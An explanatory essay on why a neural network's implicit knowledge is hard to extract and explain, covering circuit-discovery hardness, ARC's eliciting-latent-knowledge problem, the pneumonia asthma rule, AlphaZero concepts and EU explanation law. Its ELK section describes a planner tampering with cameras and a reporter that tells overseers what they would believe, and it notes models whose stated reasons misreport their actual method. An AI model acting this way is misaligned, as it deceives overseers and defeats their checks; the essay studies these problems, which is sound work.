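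| With some answers fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in NP if the right hint lets someone quickly confirm a "yes". For the question in the top row, the hint is the list of answers to change, and running the model once confirms that those changes work. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial method for one would give a polynomial method for all of them. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. For coNP, the hint confirms a "no" instead. Σ₂ᵖ is harder still, because even checking a proposed set of answers is a hard problem. #P contains the corresponding counting problems.

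In a one-layer network, each answer adds a fixed amount to a total score, so the best way to reverse a decision is to change the answers that contributed most to it. This doesn't work with several layers, because the effect of one answer can depend on all the others.

The proofs use the fact that such a network can imitate any logical formula. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 0 or 1, two such units give NOT and AND:

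NOT x = ReLU(1 − x)

x₁ AND … AND xₙ = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1))

The second is 1 only if all n inputs are 1. Any logical formula can be built from these two parts, so a general method for telling whether some input makes a network answer "yes" could also be used to tell whether any given formula can be true. That is satisfiability (SAT), the best-known NP-complete problem. Trying every possibility takes exponential time.

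A slightly different question can be far easier to answer. Counting the accepted applications exactly is hard, but anyone can estimate the accepted share to within about one percentage point by filling in the unfixed answers at random 10,000 times. That estimate is good enough if the share is 30 per cent, but useless if the share is one in a trillion and the examiner needs to know whether it is zero.

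In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to find a circuit, which they define as a subset of a network's neurons. Their basic problem takes a network, one input and a number u, and asks whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output as the full network on that input when all the other neurons are removed. This problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

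Both versions stay hard when the network has few layers. Finding a circuit is also hard when it only has to be close to the smallest possible size, or when the method only has to be right with high probability. Adolfi and colleagues proved similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and a small set whose activations, when copied from another input, make the network produce that input's output.

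The search is the hard part in all of these. Once researchers suspect that a particular pattern stands for "spider", replacing it with the pattern for "ant" takes little more than running the model again. They can't be sure they have found the smallest set of neurons that would have the same effect, but they may not need the smallest set.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify useful tasks that take only polynomial time. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output, plus a single neuron in it whose removal breaks it. This is easier because neurons can be removed from the full network one at a time until what remains no longer gives the right output. The last neuron removed is essential to the circuit that existed just before, though that circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

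Popular tools for finding circuits work in much this way, testing components one at a time and removing those that hardly affect the output. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these tools in effect solve the easier problem, which would explain why the circuits they find often include unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. Newer methods also keep the amount of computation manageable. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the network. We can't expect a polynomial method like this to find the smallest circuit in every network.

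Under widely held cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain behaviour that no efficient examiner would find. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) discusses this possibility.

Before attributing a failure to computational limits, an examiner should write down the exact question and check whether a hardness proof covers it. If one does, an approximate answer or a larger circuit may still be good enough. Timing the best method on networks of several sizes also helps, since running time may grow much more slowly in practice than in the worst case.

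### People may lack the concept

An examiner might recover a representation, show that the model uses it, and still be unable to say what it means. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in some language models as combining positions on a helix. A child who can add but hasn't learned trigonometry would not understand that explanation. An expert might likewise be unable to understand a representation for which no field has a concept yet.

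The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI safety, expects this to be common. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a full explanation of a neural network as a text in a formal language that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the text to estimate how the network behaves, so the explanation could succeed even if no person ever understood it.

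One way to test this is to give a program the unexplained representation and have it predict what the model will do on new inputs, then have people predict the same thing from the best available description in words. If the program does well and the people do badly, the information is accessible, but people lack a description they can use. If both do badly, there may be nothing there to understand, or the examiner may have picked out the wrong representation.

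A gap between the program and the people doesn't prove that the concept is beyond human reach. The description may just be poor, or people may be able to learn the concept with practice.

### Nobody may be able to check the answer

An examiner may get the right answer out of a model and still have no way to tell that it is right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for ARC. They imagine a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the predictions to choose actions whose results will look good. But some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever has really happened.

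ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault. Suppose a plan would let a thief take the diamond and hack the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict the video correctly, the model may have to represent both the theft and the hacking, but people watching the video would see only the diamond.

Developers could train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond safe?" They would train it on situations that people understand and have labeled. ARC describes two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator puts what the model represents into words. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

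| Situation | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

In the first two situations, both reporters' answers match the label, so training can't favour one over the other. They differ only in the third, which is the one that matters. Adding cases like the third to the training data would make things worse if the people labelling them were also fooled, because training would penalise the translator's correct answers.

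*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how the model's representation of the world maps onto a human one. A system that simulates human answers doesn't need that mapping if it can predict what people will say from the video alone. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar on a small scale when their unsupervised probes learned to predict the opinion of Alice, a character in the prompts.

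The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes one group of proposals that starts from two worlds in which the camera shows the same thing, but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so these proposals reward reporters whose answers depend on what is happening in the world. But a reporter could also earn this reward by letting its answers vary with some irrelevant detail of the model's state.

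ARC wrote in its contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that for every training strategy it had thought of, it could describe a case where the model would give clearly bad answers despite knowing better. It added that such cases might or might not arise in practice. ARC's failure to find a strategy that avoids these cases does not prove that no strategy can work.

An examiner can test a reporter by hiding some evidence from the people who write the labels. If a second camera covers the vault, the labelers could work without its footage, and the examiner could use that footage to check the reporter on cases where the first camera was misleading. A reporter that passes is at least not simulating someone who saw only the first camera. It might still be simulating someone who saw both, so the test provides little evidence about how the reporter would handle tampering that would fool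 every sensor.

The problem doesn't arise for answers that are easy to verify. If a model gives 43 and 37 as the factors of 1591, anyone can check them by multiplying, so it doesn't matter how the model found them or whether it is honest.

### Whether trained networks are easier

The hardness proofs concern worst cases. They show that no polynomial-time method works for every network unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. But the hard networks in these proofs often encode logic puzzles, and nobody would train them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and call for an analysis that better reflects how hard particular kinds of model are to interpret in practice.

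Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing tools give inconsistent results and often find circuits that don't match the network's behaviour. This evidence is fairly weak, since the tools could be doing badly either because the problem is hard or because they are at an early stage. Adolfi and colleagues also point out that the single-input versions of their problems can be converted into SAT, which existing programs often solve well in practice.

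The Alignment Research Center works on the assumption that structure always has an explanation. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The center's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible logic circuits, which are networks of logic gates in which every output comes from exactly one input.

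Take a circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The chance of there being none is roughly

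(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that a single polynomial-time program, given a circuit and a hint of polynomial length, can accept every circuit with the property when the hint is suitable, yet reject 99 per cent of random circuits whatever the hint. The hint serves as the explanation, since it can describe whatever structure makes the coincidence unsurprising. It doesn't have to be a proof, and the program may wrongly accept some circuits.

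That tolerance matters because if the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false. Nobody has proved ARC's weaker version. Hilton, who works at ARC, reports that a similar principle held in the simpler setting of counting triangles, but for a relatively uninteresting reason.

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a hint exists, and finding it could still be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore has a more demanding hypothesis about trained networks, in which a second program builds an explanation of the network as it trains, taking no more than a fixed multiple of the training time. Given this explanation, an estimator should predict the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would for the same amount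 of computation. ARC also requires the estimator to base its predictions on the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

The benefit would be greatest for rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs.

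The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has achieved something like this for networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of such networks without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate some probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to measure. However, the method relies on the weights being random and doesn't yet track the kind of structure that trained networks contain. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which the estimator has to use structure.

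David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that everything in a network can be explained. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that "Obama" often follows "Barack" simply because that is the man's name. If we may accept this as a brute fact, it is unclear why we shouldn't also accept "the model always behaves well" as one. ARC replied in 2026 that its researchers now accept brute facts only about the data, and expect to explain everything that is purely computation. For example, they think it should be possible to work out from a chess model's weights how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning against a given opponent. This restriction makes the hypothesis stronger and easier to refute, but ARC hasn't yet shown that such explanations can be found.

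In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who now leads ARC, thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks below 50%.

That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The hardness proofs are a good reason not to demand the smallest circuit or a guarantee that covers every input, but they don't justify giving up on a particular trained network. However, ARC's results on random networks don't show that trained ones are easy.

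### Which limits depend on the examiner

Only one of the five limits, lost information, applies no matter who examines the model or what resources they have. If the weights contain no trace of a fact, more computation and better tools can't recover it from them. Another model's weights may still contain the fact.

No amount of effort can retrieve an item that isn't stored, but that doesn't rule out learning the same thing another way. Dennett's chess program stores no rule about bringing its queen out early, yet anyone who plays a few games against it can learn that it does so.

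The computational limit depends on the computing budget, the size of the network and the exact question. Its growth rate doesn't depend on who examines the network, if the usual assumptions about NP hold. But someone who watched the training may have information that would be infeasible to work out from the finished weights.

Whether people lack a concept depends on the audience, and it can change as they learn or invent new vocabulary. Whether an examiner can check an answer depends on what else they can observe. Someone with only one camera can't tell whether the diamond is still in the vault, but they could find out if they were able to open it.

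## Using implicit knowledge to explain a system's decisions

Someone who is refused a loan wants to know what counted against them, and perhaps what to change before applying again. The lender's auditor wants to know whether the same fault affects other applicants. Neither needs all of the system's knowledge. An explanation has to name the factors that caused the decision in terms its reader can use, and producing it can't take more work than someone is willing to do. A printout of every weight and activation would contain all the causes, but no applicant could use it, and a simple explanation such as "Your income was too low" may be false.

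### Three ways to explain a decision

The quickest way to get an explanation of a model's decision is to ask the model. It answers in seconds and in ordinary language, but it can leave out the real cause, as when Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1 but had used a different method. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating such answers as knowledge extracted from the model, because a model's stated reasons may not match what drives its behaviour. Qwen3 8B, for example, usually failed to predict when a hint would change its answer.

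An examiner can study the system from outside or look at its internals. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a network that answered questions about photographs by looking at one small patch at a time. When researchers asked whether a room had drapes, the network started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed, rather than looking for a window, apparently because the bedrooms in its training pictures often had drapes. The network would have had no way to report this. But an examiner can report only what the tools detect, and verbalisers add invented details. The hardness results also rule out any efficient method that always finds the shortest explanation.

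The remaining way is to fit a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, to the network's decisions. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, compares this to summarising a long book, where a shorter summary has to leave out more. The best simple model is the one that minimises

disagreement with the network + λ × size of the simple model

where λ sets how much the reader values brevity. Suppose a network has decided 1,000 loan applications. A list of 3 rules disagrees with it on 100 of them, and a list of 30 rules disagrees on 30. If λ is 1, the short list scores 103 and the long one 60, so the long one is better. If λ is 5, the scores are 115 and 180, and the short one is better. But the short list gives the wrong decision for one applicant in ten, so it can't explain those decisions at all.

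Even if the rules always matched the network's decisions, the two might use different factors, just as "pointy ears" and "slitted pupils" can pick out the same cats. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raises this objection in the Nautilus article. Many explanations may fit what a complex model does, and nothing stops people from choosing the one they like. Rudin builds readable models that make the decision themselves, so the explanation is the same computation that produced the decision.

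### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each factor a fixed weight and adds up the results.

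The project also tried a method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a system that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

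The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the data. But they worried that the networks had learned other patterns of this kind that nobody had thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive care. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

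Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets two decades later, with a kind of model that is both readable and accurate. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 per cent died, with 46 facts about each. The model has the form

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that gives a score for one fact, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ gives a score for a pair of facts. The model adds up the scores, and the function g relates the total to a probability. The model has 56 parts, 46 for single facts and 10 for pairs, and each can be drawn as a graph. The age curve runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. If the scores are log odds, as in logistic regression, the difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.8.

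| Model | AUC on the pneumonia data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Curves for single facts only | 0.854 |
| Curves plus 10 pairs | 0.858 |

On this dataset, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02. The readable model beat logistic regression by 0.014, so making it readable sacrificed little or no accuracy here. It had learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. A doctor can delete or redraw any of these graphs without changing the rest of the model.

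The graphs didn't show why asthma lowered the score. None of the 46 facts recorded the hospitals' policy, so people who knew the hospitals had to supply the reason. Gao and colleagues distinguish three things that an extracted rule can get right: what the model does, how the world produced the data, and what will happen if someone acts on the rule. The asthma rule described the model correctly but failed on the other two, because asthma itself doesn't protect anyone.

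Whether the rule is a fault depends on what the model is for. In a talk on the same data, Caruana (2022) noted that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. He also recommended being suspicious of sudden jumps in risk at round numbers, because they nearly always come from human habits or policies.

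Anyone who suspected that a neural network had learned the asthma rule could have tested for it by changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in each asthmatic patient's record and running the network again. An examiner with no suspicions could do the same for all 46 facts and all 1,035 pairs of facts. For 14,199 patients, that makes about 15 million runs, which a modern computer could finish quickly with a network this small. This would probably have exposed the problem the team feared, provided a doctor looked through the results. Patterns that involve many facts at once are harder to find, because 46 facts have about 70 trillion combinations. The method also requires a list of named facts to change, which a language model reading a patient's notes doesn't have.

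### Teaching chess concepts that have no name

All the factors in the pneumonia data had names. A network may also rely on something people have no word for, and then even a correct explanation might be useless to its reader. Chess is a good test of this, because people have studied the game for centuries and have names for most of what they know about it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

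*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human chess concepts from the trained network. But strong play may depend partly on something other than these concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes identified human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent from its deeper ones. As with any probe, though, the drop might mean that the deeper layers store the same concepts in a more complicated form.

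In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help someone else solve a task, and assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations.

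To find such directions, they used the search AlphaZero carries out before each move. The search produces a preferred line of play and many worse ones. If AlphaZero prefers the first line because it makes more use of some concept, the activations z⁺ along that line should score higher on v than the activations z⁻ along a worse line:

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ at each step

The researchers chose the direction that relies on the fewest and smallest numbers among those that satisfy this inequality for several worse lines. A preferred line may also avoid something, such as losing a piece, in which case the inequality is reversed. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since little can explain a choice between them. The method doesn't require anyone to guess the concept in advance.

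Many concepts found this way would be meaningless or already known, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they trained another program on positions that illustrate each concept, and kept the concept only if the program got better at handling similar positions. The second filter removed concepts that human games also contain. The researchers ran thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions needed to describe the activations for each set of games. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games needed more directions, although their raw positions were, if anything, less varied. The researchers kept concepts that used these extra directions.

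In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are lined up against Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say any such label oversimplifies it.

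The researchers therefore taught the concepts through examples. Four of the world's leading grandmasters first tried to solve a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and finally tried new positions that called for the same concepts. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lessons than before. Their comments also showed that they understood the plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of chess.

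This is encouraging evidence that people can learn a concept from a network without having a name for it. But only four people took part, and there was no comparison group that practised on positions without being taught, so practice or easier positions in the final test may explain some of the improvement. The pupils were also about as well prepared as anyone could be, whereas a patient or a loan applicant doesn't have decades of training in the subject of the decision.

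The grandmasters learned when to play a certain kind of move, but this does not explain why AlphaZero played it in a particular game. To explain that, an examiner would also have to show that weakening the concept in the network's activations changes the move.

### Giving a model new words

A word would be more convenient than examples, which take time to study. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add new words to a model's vocabulary. They keep the model's weights fixed and train only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example contains a question, the request "Give me a … answer" with the new word in the gap, and an answer with some property, such as being a single sentence. Training adjusts the embedding until the word makes the model produce such answers.

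They taught Gemma 3 4B seven words in this way, each with 2,100 examples, and then asked the model what each word meant. The training had included no definitions, so the model had to work out a meaning from the embedding alone. To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the word's effect it reproduced. For example, the model normally wrote about 43 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence word had 1.2 on average, so a description that brings the model down to 22 sentences closes half of the gap.

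| Property of the answers | New word | Model's description of it | Best synonym the model gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap, compared with 92 per cent for the words themselves. The model can therefore often put into words what it has learned from examples, whereas Claude failed to do this for its method of addition. The result for "like" shows that it doesn't always work, and Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, adds that nobody yet knows when it does.

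A description that works on the model can still mislead a person. In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the word for single-sentence answers, which looked like a mistake. But when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65 per cent of the gap to a single sentence. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. One of the model's descriptions of the word for wrong answers could also mislead, because it mentioned broken-off sentences and random characters. A reader would expect gibberish, but the word refers to fluent answers that contain a wrong fact.

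These experiments are a weaker test than the chess study, because people already have names for flattery and short answers. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a nameless concept by introducing a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model considers more probable. The word could produce such answers, while a few examples in the prompt generally could not. Such a word lets people ask for the property and combine it with others in a sentence, but it doesn't help them recognise the property themselves, as the grandmasters learned to do with chess concepts.

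### Which kinds of opacity can be reduced

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity in neural networks. A network has inference-opacity if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training-opacity if they can't say how its weights resulted from its training data. A rejected applicant needs to know why the network gave its output. Training-opacity matters to whoever has to prevent a mistaken rejection from recurring.

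To find the causes, Søgaard takes a model that everyone finds easy to follow, adds one feature of neural networks, and considers whether the model is still easy to follow.

| Feature of neural networks | What happens to a simple model that has it | Inference-opacity | Training-opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large size | Nobody can follow a decision tree with a million branches | yes | no |
| Continuous values | "Taller than six feet and older than 15" is still clear | no | no |
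| Nonlinearity | People understand tax bands, where the rate changes at a threshold | no | no |
| Internal variables with no set meaning | Mass is a useful shorthand for volume times density | no | no |
| Training in batches whose order matters | Even two weights may depend on the order of millions of examples | no | yes |

If a network is opaque because of its size, a much smaller model might be clearer, but replacing the network's continuous values with zeros and ones won't help. Even removing 19 of every 20 weights, which often reduces accuracy only slightly, leaves 50,000 in a network that had a million. Training-opacity is harder to reduce, because doing so requires a complete record of the training and some way to summarise it. Søgaard compares this to asking how a person came to be who they are.

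Søgaard admits to having no proof that size is the only cause of inference-opacity. A small model built from unfamiliar concepts might also be opaque. The chess study gives Søgaard some support, since the grandmasters could learn unfamiliar concepts when they received them a few at a time. The asthma rule complicates the other half of the account, because a full record of how each example changed the weights would not have included the hospitals' policy. Even perfect insight into the training would therefore not have explained why the pattern was there.

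Others think some opacity is unavoidable and that we should accept it, as we do with human experts. The Nautilus article cites a saying that any accurate model of the visual system may have to be as complicated as the real thing. It also reports computer scientist Zachary Lipton's view that researchers working with enormous datasets can choose to "place faith in empirical success". People similarly trust experienced doctors because of their results.

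Søgaard agrees that doctors are opaque and imagines one, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When Mary diagnoses sleep apnea in another man with bushy eyebrows, nobody can establish whether the eyebrows influenced her. She may not know herself, and she may have forgotten the earlier patients. With a network, researchers can record the full computation and repeat it with the eyebrows removed. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people.

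The pneumonia case shows the weakness of relying on results. The neural networks had the best results of any method, but the test patients with asthma had received the same special care as those in the training data. The asthma rule therefore made the predictions more accurate, and a larger test of the same kind would have supported it even more strongly. Good results justify trust only if the conditions stay the same, and using the model to decide who gets treatment would have changed them.

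The Nautilus article gives an older example of the same point. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used a program that tried thousands of arrangements of electronic components to find a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The circuit it found worked almost perfectly, although some of the components it needed weren't connected to the rest and affected them through slight electrical interference. The circuit failed when Thompson copied the layout to other components or when the temperature changed. He learned that it depended on its surroundings only by taking it apart.

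### Writing implicit knowledge down in records

If a network's knowledge is hard to read inside the network, people could write it down and check it outside it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that knowledge usually stays implicit because documenting it costs more than anyone expects to gain. They propose a standard record, the Knowledge Object, which contains a claim, the evidence for it, the conditions under which it holds, and who has checked it.

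In their example, a programming assistant's advice becomes the claim that a certain way of sharing one database connection causes errors above 100 requests per second. The evidence is twelve reports on past failures and some load tests. A senior engineer, Alice, checks the claim for web services and signs it. Six weeks later her colleague Bob finds an exception and adds it. Anyone who asks later sees the claim, Alice's approval and Bob's correction.

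Gao and colleagues propose a similar record with five parts: the content, its form (such as text or an equation), the conditions under which it holds, its origin, and its status (observed, inferred or only suspected). They stress that the records must be separate from any one model, because companies replace their AI agents within months while a record may have to last for years. The conditions would have been the important part for the asthma rule. "Asthmatics with pneumonia have a lower risk of dying" is dangerous on its own, but harmless with the condition "when hospitals send them straight to intensive care".

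People can't check everything a model produces, but Liu and colleagues argue that most claims need only a label marking them as unchecked. They compare this to Wikipedia, where only about 0.1 per cent of articles go through the most rigorous review. They add that once one engineer has checked a claim, 99 others can rely on the result. This seems right for claims that many people need, but it helps less with the rare questions where a model's judgement is hardest to replace.

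A more serious limitation is that a record can be true without being the reason for a decision. Liu and colleagues would write the records from conversations and other joint work between people and AI systems, not from a model's weights, so the assistant might recommend against sharing a connection for a reason other than Alice's twelve reports. Records can explain decisions if the system must consult them and its decisions depend on them. An examiner can test this dependence by altering a record and checking whether the decision changes. Gao and colleagues also found no general, validated way to extract explicit rules from the large pretrained models now available for tables and time series.

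### What an explanation costs for one decision and for a million

Someone can produce an explanation on demand, when a person asks about a decision, or prepare it in advance, by making the system readable or checking its rules before it decides anything. If preparation costs F and each explanation then costs c, explaining n decisions costs

F + n × c

Prepared methods have a high F and a c near zero, while on-demand methods have a low F and a higher c. The estimates below assume $100 per hour of expert work, $10 per million tokens and $3 per GPU-hour. These prices are illustrative, but the differences between the methods are too large to depend much on the exact prices.

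| Method | Assumed work | One decision | A million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own account | 300 tokens each | $0.003 | $3,000 |
| Verbaliser | 576 GPU-hours of training, then 50 descriptions of 500 tokens each | about $1,700 | about $252,000 |
| Tracing by hand | 3 hours each | $300 | $300 million |
| Readable model with 56 graphs | 1 hour to check each graph, once | $5,600 | $5,600 |

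Tracing a million decisions by hand would take about 1,800 people a full year. The readable model takes less work than tracing from the nineteenth decision on. The model's own account takes less work than the readable model for up to nearly two million decisions, but that comparison is of little use because only the readable model is certain to give the real factors.

People have to repeat the preparation when the model changes. If a company replaces its model after every 10,000 decisions, checking the graphs costs 56 cents per decision instead of about half a cent. Preparation also works only when people know what kind of decision is coming. A model that predicts pneumonia deaths always receives the same 46 facts, but nobody can draw graphs in advance for everything a chatbot might be asked.

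For systems like that, an organisation can explain a sample of the decisions. Suppose a hidden fault affects 1 per cent of decisions, and a trace always reveals it in any decision it affects. Tracing 100 randomly chosen decisions would cost $30,000 and miss the fault 37 per cent of the time. Tracing 300 would cost $90,000 and miss it 5 per cent of the time. Sampling protects the public from common faults, but applicants whose decisions weren't in the sample get no explanation.

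### What European law requires

When the Nautilus article appeared, the European Union was planning a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but legislators had not specified how much a company would have to reveal. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a more precise answer in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract for about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that they might not be able to pay. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result.

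The court ruled that under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court in charge, which then decides how much the person may see.

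Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people whose health, safety or fundamental rights suffer from a decision involving certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the privacy rule, this also covers decisions in which a person has the final word. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest, so the dates in the current version of the Act may differ.

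For a typical credit score, present methods can probably provide what the two laws require, which is less than a full account of what happens inside a network. If the score comes from a readable model, the lender can list the largest contributions to it. If it comes from a network, the lender can change one input at a time and report, for example, that the customer would have passed with 200 euros more income a month. The court didn't ask for the smallest set of changes that would reverse a decision, which can be infeasible to find for a large network.

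It is much less clear that a lender could comply if a language model read the whole application, including letters and bank statements, and recommended a decision. The model's own account would be concise and easy to understand, but it might not describe the principles "actually applied". The lender could alter the stated income or remove a letter, rerun the model several times, and report which changes affected the recommendation. These tests would provide the kind of information the court described, but only for the items the lender thought to change. If the model guessed the applicant's native language from the wording of a letter and counted it against them, the tests would miss this unless someone also thought to rewrite the letter.
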